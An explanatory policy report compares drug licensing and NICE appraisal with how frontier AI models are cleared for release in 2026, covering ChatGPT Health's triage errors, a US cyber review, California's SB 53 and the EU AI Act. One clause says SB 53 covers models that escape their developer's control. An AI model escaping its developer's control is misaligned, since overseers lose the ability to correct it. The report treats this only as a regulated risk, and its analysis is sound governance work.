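# Separating permission to release from endorsement for high-stakes use of frontier AI

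## Permission and endorsement as two decisions

Health systems usually make two decisions about a new medicine. A regulator decides whether a company may sell it, and a second body decides whether the evidence justifies using and paying for it in place of existing care. The question for AI governance is whether to copy this arrangement by separating legal permission to release a frontier AI model from a graded public judgement on each high-stakes use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A use is high-stakes if an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or safety, or disrupt essential services.

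"Permission" here covers any legal or official decision that a developer may release or sell a product, and the absence of a rule against doing so. "Endorsement" is a public judgement, by a body independent of the developer, that the evidence supports a named use in a named setting.

A product can have permission without endorsement. ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, can read a user's medical records and answer questions about symptoms and test results. It launched in January 2026 and opened to adults across the United States on 23 July, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had revised its guidance on clinical software the day before the January launch, but Digital Health Insights reported that the revision did not directly address health chatbots for consumers. OpenAI may therefore offer the product.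 No independent public body appears to recommend it for deciding how urgently to seek care, and early results for that use are poor. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced the first independent safety evaluation. Researchers gave the chatbot 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, and compared its advice with the urgency levels that three physicians had assigned. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency, but AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it rated 52% of true emergencies too low and 65% of non-urgent cases too high. It advised evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, who should go straight to an emergency department.

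### What the regulator asks and what the payer asks

In the United Kingdom the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It reviews a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy (whether it works in trials) and grants a licence if it finds that the benefits of taking the medicine outweigh the risks, according to The King's Fund's *Access to new medicines in the English NHS* (2020).

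The second decision belongs to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NICE practises health technology assessment (HTA), the systematic comparison of a treatment, test or device with existing care (the comparator). NICE asks whether a new medicine is better than what patients get now, for which patients, and at what cost. According to NICE's *Types of recommendation*, a company can obtain a licence without any evidence of how its drug compares with similar treatments in the NHS, or of how well it works in everyone with the condition.

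One reason to give permission and endorsement to separate bodies is that they weigh benefits and harms over different people, according to *Why licensing authorities need to consider the net value of new drugs* (McCabe, Claxton and O'Hagan, 2008). A licensing authority protects consumers. It looks only at patients with the disease in question, and leaves each of them free to decide whether a safe and effective drug is worth their own money. A payer with a fixed budget must also count the opportunity cost, which is the health that other patients lose when money goes on this drug instead of on their care. Michael Rawlins, then the chair of NICE, had argued that considering price in licensing would override citizens' equal right to safe and effective treatment and would muddle two separate judgements. McCabe and his colleagues accept this argument for the licence itself. They want value for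 money to count only when a regulator chooses which drugs to fast-track, since a fast track already treats some patients better than others.

The payer's question, whether a drug is value for money, came later. Companies already had to show quality, safety and efficacy to reach the market, and the industry came to call value for money the "fourth hurdle". *Inclusion of cost effectiveness in licensing requirements of new drugs* (Taylor, Drummond and colleagues, 2004) dates the first formal rules to Australia, which since 1993 has required economic evidence before publicly funding a new drug. The UK government set up NICE in 1999.

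The two decisions differ in substance but are made close together. According to NICE's *UK licensing and technology appraisals*, NICE aims to publish its guidance on the day the MHRA grants the licence, and holds the guidance back if the licence is late.

### Cost per QALY

NICE needs a common unit of health to compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines length of life with its quality. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state rated half as good counts as 0.5. Cost per QALY is a treatment's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it gives, both measured against existing care.

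Suppose the existing drug costs £10,000 and gives a patient four years at a quality of 0.5, or 2 QALYs. A new drug costs £40,000 and gives five years at 0.6, or 3 QALYs. The new drug therefore provides 1 more QALY for an extra £30,000. This figure depends on the comparator. If an untreated patient would have 1.5 QALYs at no cost, the new drug costs about £26,700 per QALY compared with no treatment. That looks like better value, even though the existing drug already provides a third of the gain.

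Whether £30,000 is acceptable depends on a threshold, which represents what the NHS must give up elsewhere. For years NICE generally accepted medicines below £20,000 per QALY and needed a stronger case for those up to £30,000. NICE says the range is now £25,000 to £35,000. McCabe and his co-authors calculate net health benefit as the QALYs gained minus the QALYs displaced, where the QALYs displaced are the extra cost divided by the threshold. At £25,000 per QALY, spending £30,000 on the new drug displaces 1.2 QALYs of other care to gain 1, a net loss of 0.2. At £35,000 it displaces about 0.86, a net gain of about 0.14.

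Ministers can now direct NICE on what that threshold should be, under regulations that the UK government (2026) brought into force on 24 March. A body can therefore be independent of developers and still take one of its most important numbers from government. NICE expects the higher range to add three to five medicines or new uses a year to the roughly 70 it already recommends. The QALY is of little use for judging an AI system in hiring or policing, but the comparison with current practice is much easier to apply there.

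### The answers an HTA body can give

HTA bodies have a wider range of decisions than regulators, whose decisions are close to a yes or a no. NICE once used 33 wordings for its recommendations and in 2024 cut them to four types across medicines and health technology. Its older list for medicines had five types and is more useful here because it separates a full yes from a yes for some patients. The examples below are NICE's own.

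| Answer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Routine use | Tenecteplase for acute ischaemic stroke in adults |
| Yes, for some patients | Use in a narrower group than the licence covers | Cladribine, for two defined groups of people with relapsing–remitting multiple sclerosis |
| Yes, while evidence is gathered | Use for a limited period, alongside data collection | Etranacogene dezaparvovec for moderately severe or severe haemophilia B |
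| Only in research | Use inside a study | Endoscopic duodenal mucosal resurfacing for insulin resistance in type 2 diabetes |
| No | No routine use | Extracorporeal carbon dioxide removal for acute hypoxic respiratory failure |

Restrictions like this are common. OHE, a health economics consultancy, calculated that they applied to 36% of NICE's positive decisions since 2000, excluding those that placed a drug in the separate Cancer Drugs Fund.

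An "only in research" decision can lead to a later endorsement. In 2000 NICE's committee said that surgeons should use keyhole surgery for colorectal cancer only within a randomised trial. The Medical Research Council ran one, and the committee recommended the operation when it reviewed the guidance in 2006. Before limiting a treatment to research, the committee considers, among other things, whether the treatment has a reasonable prospect of proving cost-effective and whether the research is feasible.

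A conditional endorsement is one given while evidence is still being gathered. It is time-limited and depends on collecting stated evidence. It must be followed by a new decision, called the exit decision, which confirms, narrows, extends or withdraws the endorsement.

### Four combinations

Permission and endorsement can each be present or absent, and AI offers cases of nearly every combination.

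Companies have legal permission to sell several AI products that help clinicians find fractures on X-rays. NICE also endorses these products conditionally, recommending them for NHS use while hospitals gather evidence.

In the US, ChatGPT Health is permitted but not endorsed as a guide to whether someone should go to hospital. The permission is open to dispute. Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the product's intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, so the FDA should treat it as an unregulated medical device and act against it.

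The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes. Such a system has no permission and probably no prospect of endorsement. A product can also be absent from a market without being banned. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, noted that in February 2026 OpenAI had not yet offered ChatGPT Health in the EU, Switzerland or the UK. That alone does not mean a regulator had refused it.

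Endorsement without permission is rare, and the AI example has to be invented. A national screening committee might recommend an AI reader of mammograms because of good trials abroad, before the country's device regulator has cleared it. The recommendation would have no practical effect until the clearance came. NICE avoids this with medicines by waiting for the licence. The closest British practice is the Early Access to Medicines Scheme, under which the MHRA evaluates promising unlicensed medicines for serious conditions and companies supply them to the NHS free of charge.

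### One release, thousands of uses

A medicine's licence specifies a condition and a group of patients, so the regulator and the HTA body assess roughly the same use. Doctors do prescribe outside the licence, but doing so departs from a stated purpose. A general-purpose model has no such stated purpose. Its developer releases it once, and users then ask it about their blood tests, tenancy disputes, job applications and computer code.

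A decision on whether to release a model cannot settle whether it is good enough for each of these uses, because the alternatives to the model and the harm from an error differ between them. A worried patient at night might otherwise call a nurse line or search the web, while a company sorting job applicants would otherwise use a recruiter. The US review of frontier models, described in the next section, concerns permission in this sense, so clearing a model for release would not settle whether it is good enough for triage.

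ChatGPT Health also changes while keeping the same name. Mount Sinai's researchers tested it as it stood in early 2026. At the July launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026). The February figures may no longer hold for either model. An endorsement would have to name a version as well as a use, or rest on continued testing, and no assessment body could do that for thousands of uses. This is a practical reason to limit endorsement to high-stakes uses.

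### How people read approval

Research on medicines suggests that many people do not understand how limited permission is. If they did, a separate decision about endorsement would matter less.

In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, physicians at Dartmouth, published a randomised online trial of 2,944 US adults from a national research panel. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that 39% of participants believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

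The trial also tested explanations as a remedy. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one approved because it reduced heart attacks and the other because it lowered cholesterol, which is a surrogate outcome (a measure used in place of the result that matters). With no explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks. Among those who first read that surrogates do not always translate into results for patients, 71% did. In a second pair, of heartburn drugs, a line saying that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs raised the share choosing the older one from 34% to 53%. Adding direct advice on what to ask for made no further difference. Even with the explanation, 29% chose the less certain cholesterol drug and 47% the less certain heartburn drug. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) reports the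 researchers' caution that these choices were hypothetical.

Later studies asked different questions and found similar misunderstandings. In an FDA survey of a nationally representative group of 1,744 adults, reported by Brennan (2019) in *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don’t Really Understand Drug Approvals*, only 25.1% understood that approval does not necessarily mean a drug will help most people who take it, and 17.5% thought an approved drug would cure the condition. More than half knew that approval means benefits outweigh risks, so the public understands the regulator's test better than its limits. Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, interviewed 30 US breast cancer patients, some of whom assumed that an approved drug was better than the standard of care, which is a question for the HTA body rather than the FDA.

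Doctors make similar mistakes. *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (Deak, 2016) describes a survey of internists and specialists, with 692 replies from 1,148 doctors contacted. When asked three questions about what approval requires, 73% got at most one right. The FDA gives a "breakthrough" label to drugs with promising early results. When offered a choice between a drug with this label and one described in words that amount to the label's definition, 94% chose the drug with the label.

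That last result should concern anyone designing a graded endorsement, because a conditional endorsement also labels evidence as promising but incomplete, and people may notice only the praise. Stating plainly what is unknown seems to help. *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* (Cherla, May 2025) reports a survey in which 1,105 US adults said whether they would take a newly approved cancer drug, read a short statement of one uncertainty in its evidence, and then answered again. The share likely to take it fell from 67.4% to 57.3%. The fall was largest, at 14.6 points, when the statement said that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours. No comparison group answered twice without reading a statement, so some of the change may come from being asked twice. All of this research concerns medicines. It is reasonable to guess that people would read an official clearance of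 an AI model in the same way, but these studies did not test that.

### What an endorsement can change

An endorsement needs consequences, and the most direct is payment or purchasing. The NHS must generally make a medicine available within three months of a NICE recommendation, but there have been exceptions. After NICE recommended the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi in 2015, NHS England delayed consistent provision while it negotiated the price, and NICE has allowed up to 12 years for the staged introduction of the weight-loss drug Mounjaro. For AI, the equivalent would be a hospital's or a ministry's purchasing rules.

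Endorsement can also shape professional standards by giving doctors, lawyers or social workers a public reference for when relying on a tool is sound practice. Without one, they rely on the regulator's approval, which the surveys suggest they overrate. American law relies heavily on professionals' understanding. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, but people use consumer chatbots without a doctor in between.

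Endorsement could also affect liability and insurance. A court could treat use within an endorsement as evidence of reasonable care, and an insurer could ask about it before covering a hospital. Even without endorsements, courts may have to consider outside evidence. In July 2026 a former pastor from Florida sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment before a nearly fatal blood clot in the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. He has also asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health until an independent audit shows that it is safe, which would make its place on the market depend on an outside judgement of the evidence. OpenAI denies the claims and says that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should not be used in place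 of medical care.

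## How frontier models are cleared for release in 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier model. Instead, the government runs a voluntary review of models' cybersecurity capabilities. President Trump created the review on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had postponed an earlier version of the order in May. The final text cut the time for review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

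### The order step by step

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the review. It has four parts.

The review starts with a test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop the test and set a threshold. The testing process is classified, though officials may share results with developers.

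The director of the NSA then decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while a model is still in development.

The developer of a covered model can next give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order sets no interval between that release and release to the public, which may come much later.

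Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The stated purposes of early access are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so on paper a developer can decline at any step.

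A high score in this test means that the model could do serious damage in the wrong hands, unlike a good result in a drug trial, which supports approval. Under the order, a high score leads only to a closer look. The order sets no minimum or maximum score for a model to go on sale, and officials issue no certificate under it at the end of the 30 days. Calling a model "cleared" can therefore mean only that officials have had a chance to examine it and are not blocking its release.

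### Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic disputed the decision but had to take the models offline, Fortune (2026) reported. Quartz (2026) reported that the government was concerned about the models' safety guardrails, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations. In July, Quartz described Fable 5 as still restricted.

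OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had shown the government the model's capabilities and its launch plans, and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It had also told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

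Later that month CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let a central government body decide which partners got new models early. Until then, Anthropic had itself chosen the early users of Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both partner lists now needed government approval. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and told reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

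### A finished framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework for the review by its August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with staff from invited companies. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so companies have had to work largely from memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September.

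The White House does not plan to publish the framework, though the order requires secrecy only for the cyber test and not for the framework itself. Outsiders have learned about its contents from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. One source told Axios in September that the government in effect expects companies to recognise such a model when they are building one.

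Several administration officials share the review, so no single agency is in charge. They want to see a nearly final model. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model during the review.

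*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework does not cover open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The exemption might help developers catch up by giving them fewer obstacles. But some makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", Nolan reported. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that most worry US officials, including those of Alibaba and DeepSeek. A hospital or a benefits office can therefore install a capable open model that the US review was not meant to cover.

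In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, and the public did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). No report of its publication had appeared by early December. The list of participants is also incomplete. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A buyer usually cannot find out whether a given model went through the review.

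In the most recent development, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate, voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in early December on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments cover how a company manages its models in general, with no mention of particular uses.

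### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on both sides of American politics say the review has become a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that several steps combined to create it, though none did so alone. In its view, OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it agreed to the limited preview of GPT-5.6, so its consent was hardly free. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

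The critics also worry about favouritism. The Center for American Progress points out that, with no published criteria, a president could in theory make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

The administration answers that companies take part voluntarily and decide for themselves when and how to release their models. It can point to section 3(c) and the order's opening, which rejects "overly burdensome regulation". A person familiar with the discussions gave a less formal explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying that companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces".

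The order's wording supports the administration's position because it neither requires companies to submit models nor penalizes them for refusing. But in June the government used export controls to force two models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a restriction it did not want. Nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if it had refused. The critics therefore have a strong case that companies face pressure, but a weaker one that every release now needs approval. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a statutory basis, and wants Congress to provide for disclosure and judicial review.

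If participation really is voluntary, major developers could stay out. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review could miss risks if they do, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if 30 days is too short.

Under either description, the government is deciding whether to permit release, and its process would be a poor template for endorsement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models. It also proposes that NIST, the government's standards institute, publish the criteria for trusted partners. The test could stay classified under this proposal, and federal agencies would still make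 the final decision.

### What California and the European Union require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes those assessments and describes any part outside evaluators played. They do not need the state's approval. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

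SB 53 covers more dangers than the federal review, including help with biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose, or an automated system that wrongly stops a family's housing benefit, is far below that threshold.

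One of the two relevant sets of duties in the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and, as Axios noted in September, report serious incidents to regulators. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. They do not require developers to get approval before release, although the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

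The Act's other set of duties applies to high-risk uses, which it lists in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and systems that triage emergency patients. AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a benefits system takes on the duties for that system, even if another company developed the model.

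The Act as passed in 2024 scheduled these high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU has since moved to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. On that timetable, a benefits agency that buys an AI system in December 2026 has about a year before the rules apply.

| Rules | What they attach to | What the developer does before release | Who has to agree |
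|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A model's cyber capability | May give the government access for up to 30 days | Nobody, according to the order |
| California's SB 53 | A model's catastrophic risks | Publishes a risk framework and a report on the model | Nobody |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The model, with extra duties for the most powerful | Prepares documentation; tests the most powerful models and reduces their risks | Nobody |
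| EU high-risk rules, once they apply | A named use or a regulated product | Shows that the system meets set requirements | Often only the developer itself; an outside body for many medical devices and some biometric systems |

The EU's high-risk rules come closest to assessing a specific use, but they are still a form of permission. They require risk management, suitable data, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but the developer does not have to show that the system does better than the caseworkers or nurses it would replace or assist. An AI system that handles benefits claims could meet every requirement and still make more mistakes than caseworkers do now.

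### What a cleared model has and has not shown

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, shows how little a clearance covers. The government saw its capabilities before its June launch, asked for a limited preview and reportedly agreed to a broad release on 8 July. About two weeks later, it was answering paying users' questions about symptoms and test results in ChatGPT Health.

An outsider can conclude from the June and July events that officials knew what the model could do and, after twelve days of restricted use, did not prevent its general release. The outsider does not know how the model scored, what the threshold was or what any tests contained. Officials presumably did not think the remaining cyber risk justified holding the model back. Nothing in the public record connects their decision to the quality of the model's medical advice.

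Assessing a model's advice on medicines would require different tests. An assessor might give the model a few hundred real medication lists, count the dangerous interactions it missed and the harmless ones it flagged, and compare its results with pharmacists'. The assessor would also need to know what patients did with the advice. For benefit claims, the assessor would compare the model's wrongful refusals and awards with those of human caseworkers, check whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups, and see how many decisions survived an appeal. A model could be good or bad at either task, whatever its ability to find flaws in software.

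The narrow scope is deliberate. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy in June as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with broader AI safety secondary. A security agency has good reason to focus on the dangers it understands, and a review that tried to cover medicine and welfare in 30 days would probably cover neither well. But buyers may assume the review covered more than it did. The surveys of patients and doctors described earlier found that many people infer too much from a drug's approval, and the makers of open models already expect customers to treat the government's review as a mark of quality.

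A model that never went through the review is not necessarily worse for these purposes. It may have fallen below the cyber threshold, or it may be outside the framework because it is open. Neither fact would help a hospital much in choosing a system to check prescriptions.

### Trusted partners and access by user

The American system already grades access, but by user. At one point in the summer of 2026, only about 100 approved organisations could use Mythos 5. Around 20 companies had access to GPT-5.6 before the public did. The order also directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

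Trusted-partner status therefore rests on a judgement about who can hold a powerful model safely and use it well in defence, whereas an endorsement would rest on evidence of how well the model does a particular task. Suppose a rural hospital gets early access to a covered model to find weaknesses in its network, and its pharmacists then start asking the model about doses. The order gives cybersecurity as a reason for early access but does not limit what a partner may ask the model to do. The hospital's trusted status would be no evidence that the answers about doses were right.

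The GPT-5.6 preview still had some features of a conditional endorsement. A small group used the model for a limited time, OpenAI continued testing, and a new decision followed. But neither the government nor OpenAI announced beforehand what evidence the preview had to produce or what result would have stopped the wider launch, so outsiders could not tell whether the decision of 8 July depended on anything learned in the twelve days before it.

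## The NHS: multiple sclerosis drugs and the Cancer Drugs Fund

In 2002 the NHS agreed to pay for four multiple sclerosis drugs that NICE had just refused. The scheme had clear rules from the start, unlike the GPT-5.6 preview. Clinics would follow patients for ten years, and analysts would check every two years whether the drugs were working as well as their trials had suggested. If they were not, prices would fall. The first results were much worse than expected, but prices did not fall.

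The NHS later set up the Cancer Drugs Fund, which at first paid for drugs that lacked NICE's support. Since 2016 the fund has been a formal system of conditional endorsement, and researchers have studied its exit decisions closely.

### Why NICE refused the multiple sclerosis drugs

Multiple sclerosis damages the nervous system and disables people over decades. Most patients start with relapses, which are attacks followed by recovery, and most of the lasting disability comes later. In the 1990s companies tested three versions of interferon beta and glatiramer acetate in trials lasting two or three years. As Palace, Duddy and colleagues explain in *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* (2018), the drugs cut relapses by about 30%, but the evidence on disability was weaker. Relapses were a surrogate outcome, and nobody knew whether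 having fewer early on would keep patients walking for longer.

NICE concluded in January 2002 that the NHS should not fund the drugs, because their cost per QALY was too high. It accepted that they might prove cost-effective over a longer period if the early effect on disability lasted. Patients' groups, professional bodies and the companies objected strongly. *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) reports that NICE then recommended that the Department of Health and the four manufacturers find a cost-effective way to supply the drugs. Ministers were already looking for one. A health minister told Parliament on 21 January that the government was discussing a "risk-sharing" scheme with the companies (Hansard, 2002).

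### How the price rule was meant to work

The scheme allowed a cost of up to £36,000 per QALY, projected over 20 years. That limit was already above £30,000, the top of the range NICE used for years.

Clinics scored each patient every year on a disability scale that runs from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from multiple sclerosis). At 6, a patient needs a stick to walk 100 metres. Analysts converted the scores into quality of life. To set a target, they used the records of untreated Canadian patients to estimate how quickly people would get worse without the drugs, then reduced that rate by the effect each drug had shown in its trials.

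If patients' results differed from the target by more than an agreed margin, the price would change until the drug again met the £36,000 limit. The Pharma Letter's *UK Department of Health's 'money back' deal for MS drugs questioned* put the margin at 20% in either direction. A drug that gave half the expected health gain would have to cost roughly half as much.

The scheme had no control group. Pickin and colleagues, who ran the monitoring in its early years, explain that many patients and doctors would have rejected a trial that left some people untreated, since the drugs were known to reduce relapses. Comparing the four drugs with one another would have avoided that objection, but the companies would not accept such a trial. The price therefore depended on how well old Canadian records represented untreated British patients.

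Control of the data was also a problem. The first monitoring team was based at the University of Sheffield, which had built the economic model that NICE used. When the contract came up again, the team did not apply because it was unhappy with the proposed terms on data access and the right to publish. Parexel, a contract research company, took over. The MS Trust, a patients' charity, owned the data and coordinated the scheme. The Department of Health and the four companies each paid a fifth of the central costs.

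### The first results and the decision on price

The first analysis appeared in December 2009, more than seven years after the first patients started treatment. *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (Boggild, Palace and colleagues, 2009) compared patients' disability after two years with the target. Disability had progressed faster than the target allowed, and even faster than in the untreated Canadian patients. The "deviation score", which measured how far patients had fallen short of the target, was 113%.

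That figure depended heavily on the method. When the analysts used patients' starting scores as the clinics had recorded them, the deviation score became −72%, meaning patients were doing better than the target. When they filled in missing second-year data from the rate of decline in the first year, it rose to 156%. The main analysis had applied a rule that did not allow a patient's disability score to improve, although real scores often do. In Pickin and colleagues' early data, 1,195 patients got worse on average and 913 got better. The Canadian records, from Ontario, were also a poor match because their scores had been smoothed.

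Boggild and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge whether the drugs were cost-effective. The committee responsible for the scheme thought it "premature at this stage" to decide on new prices, and the NHS kept paying close to full price.

In 2010 the BMJ published four papers on what had gone wrong. Straight Statistics, a campaign for the better use of statistics, summarised them in a hostile account of the affair, *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*. James Raftery of Southampton University calculated that the scheme cost £50 million a year, possibly twice that. Christopher McCabe of Leeds University and his colleagues blamed the late publication on the role of the MS Trust, which had campaigned for the drugs and appealed against NICE's refusal. The neurologist Neil Scolding defended the scheme, arguing that nobody should take its results seriously because it was unblinded and unrandomised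 and used an unsuitable measure of disability. Straight Statistics found this astonishing, because all the parties had agreed the method at the start.

Straight Statistics also complained that most of the people running the scheme had an interest in its success, while the local NHS bodies that paid for the drugs had no seat on its scientific advisory group. Palace and colleagues describe a more independent arrangement for the final analysis, in which academics approved the statistical plan and the companies attended only as observers, with no part in collecting or analysing the data. But Palace and colleagues do not list the local NHS bodies among those who attended.

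The committee had good scientific reasons to distrust the first result. It changed sign depending on how the analysis handled starting scores, and it would have been absurd to ask companies to pay the NHS to take their drugs on that basis. But the parties had chosen the comparator and the rules themselves, and they had not agreed what to do if these proved unsound. The existing price therefore continued once the result was in doubt, which suited the companies.

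### Better results with a different comparator

The scheme replaced the Ontario records with those of untreated patients in British Columbia and added a second statistical model, built at the University of Bristol, to check the first. The results improved greatly. Duddy and Palace report in *The UK Risk-Sharing Scheme for interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* that the drugs had to reduce patients' loss of quality of life by 38% to be cost-effective. After six years, both models estimated a reduction of 42%.

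The final analysis covered 4,862 patients, most of them followed for at least nine years. Palace and colleagues estimate that treated patients took a median of 12.5 years to need a walking stick, against 8.4 years without treatment. Over ten years the drugs reduced the loss of quality of life by 23% or 24%, depending on the model. Estimates of how much the drugs reduced the worsening of disability varied more, from 28% in the Bristol model to only 7% in the original model, although a version of the original that let the rate of decline change over time gave 24%.

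The benefit also shrank over time. For patients who began with the relapsing form of the disease, the Bristol model estimated that treatment reduced lost quality of life by 72% after two years, 50% after four, 38% after six, 26% after eight and 24% after ten. NIHR CLAHRC West Midlands, a research partnership that supported one of the study's authors, concluded that the benefit over ten years still justified the cost. Palace and colleagues were more cautious and wrote that the weakening effect might not justify the price in some countries. The weakening effect also raised the question of whether some patients should eventually stop treatment.

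The figure of 72% at two years shows how much the comparator mattered. In 2009 the analysts had found much the same patients doing worse after two years than people with no treatment. The later analysis used the same patient histories with a different comparator and different rules.

The later results are more believable than the first. The estimated effect on disability at two years was close to that in the randomised trials, and predictions based on the British Columbia records matched what happened to a group of untreated patients in Wales. Some doubt remains because the comparison patients came from 1980 to 1995. If multiple sclerosis has become milder since then, part of the apparent benefit would have occurred without the drugs. Palace and colleagues found no sign of such a change in recent patients from British Columbia or Wales.

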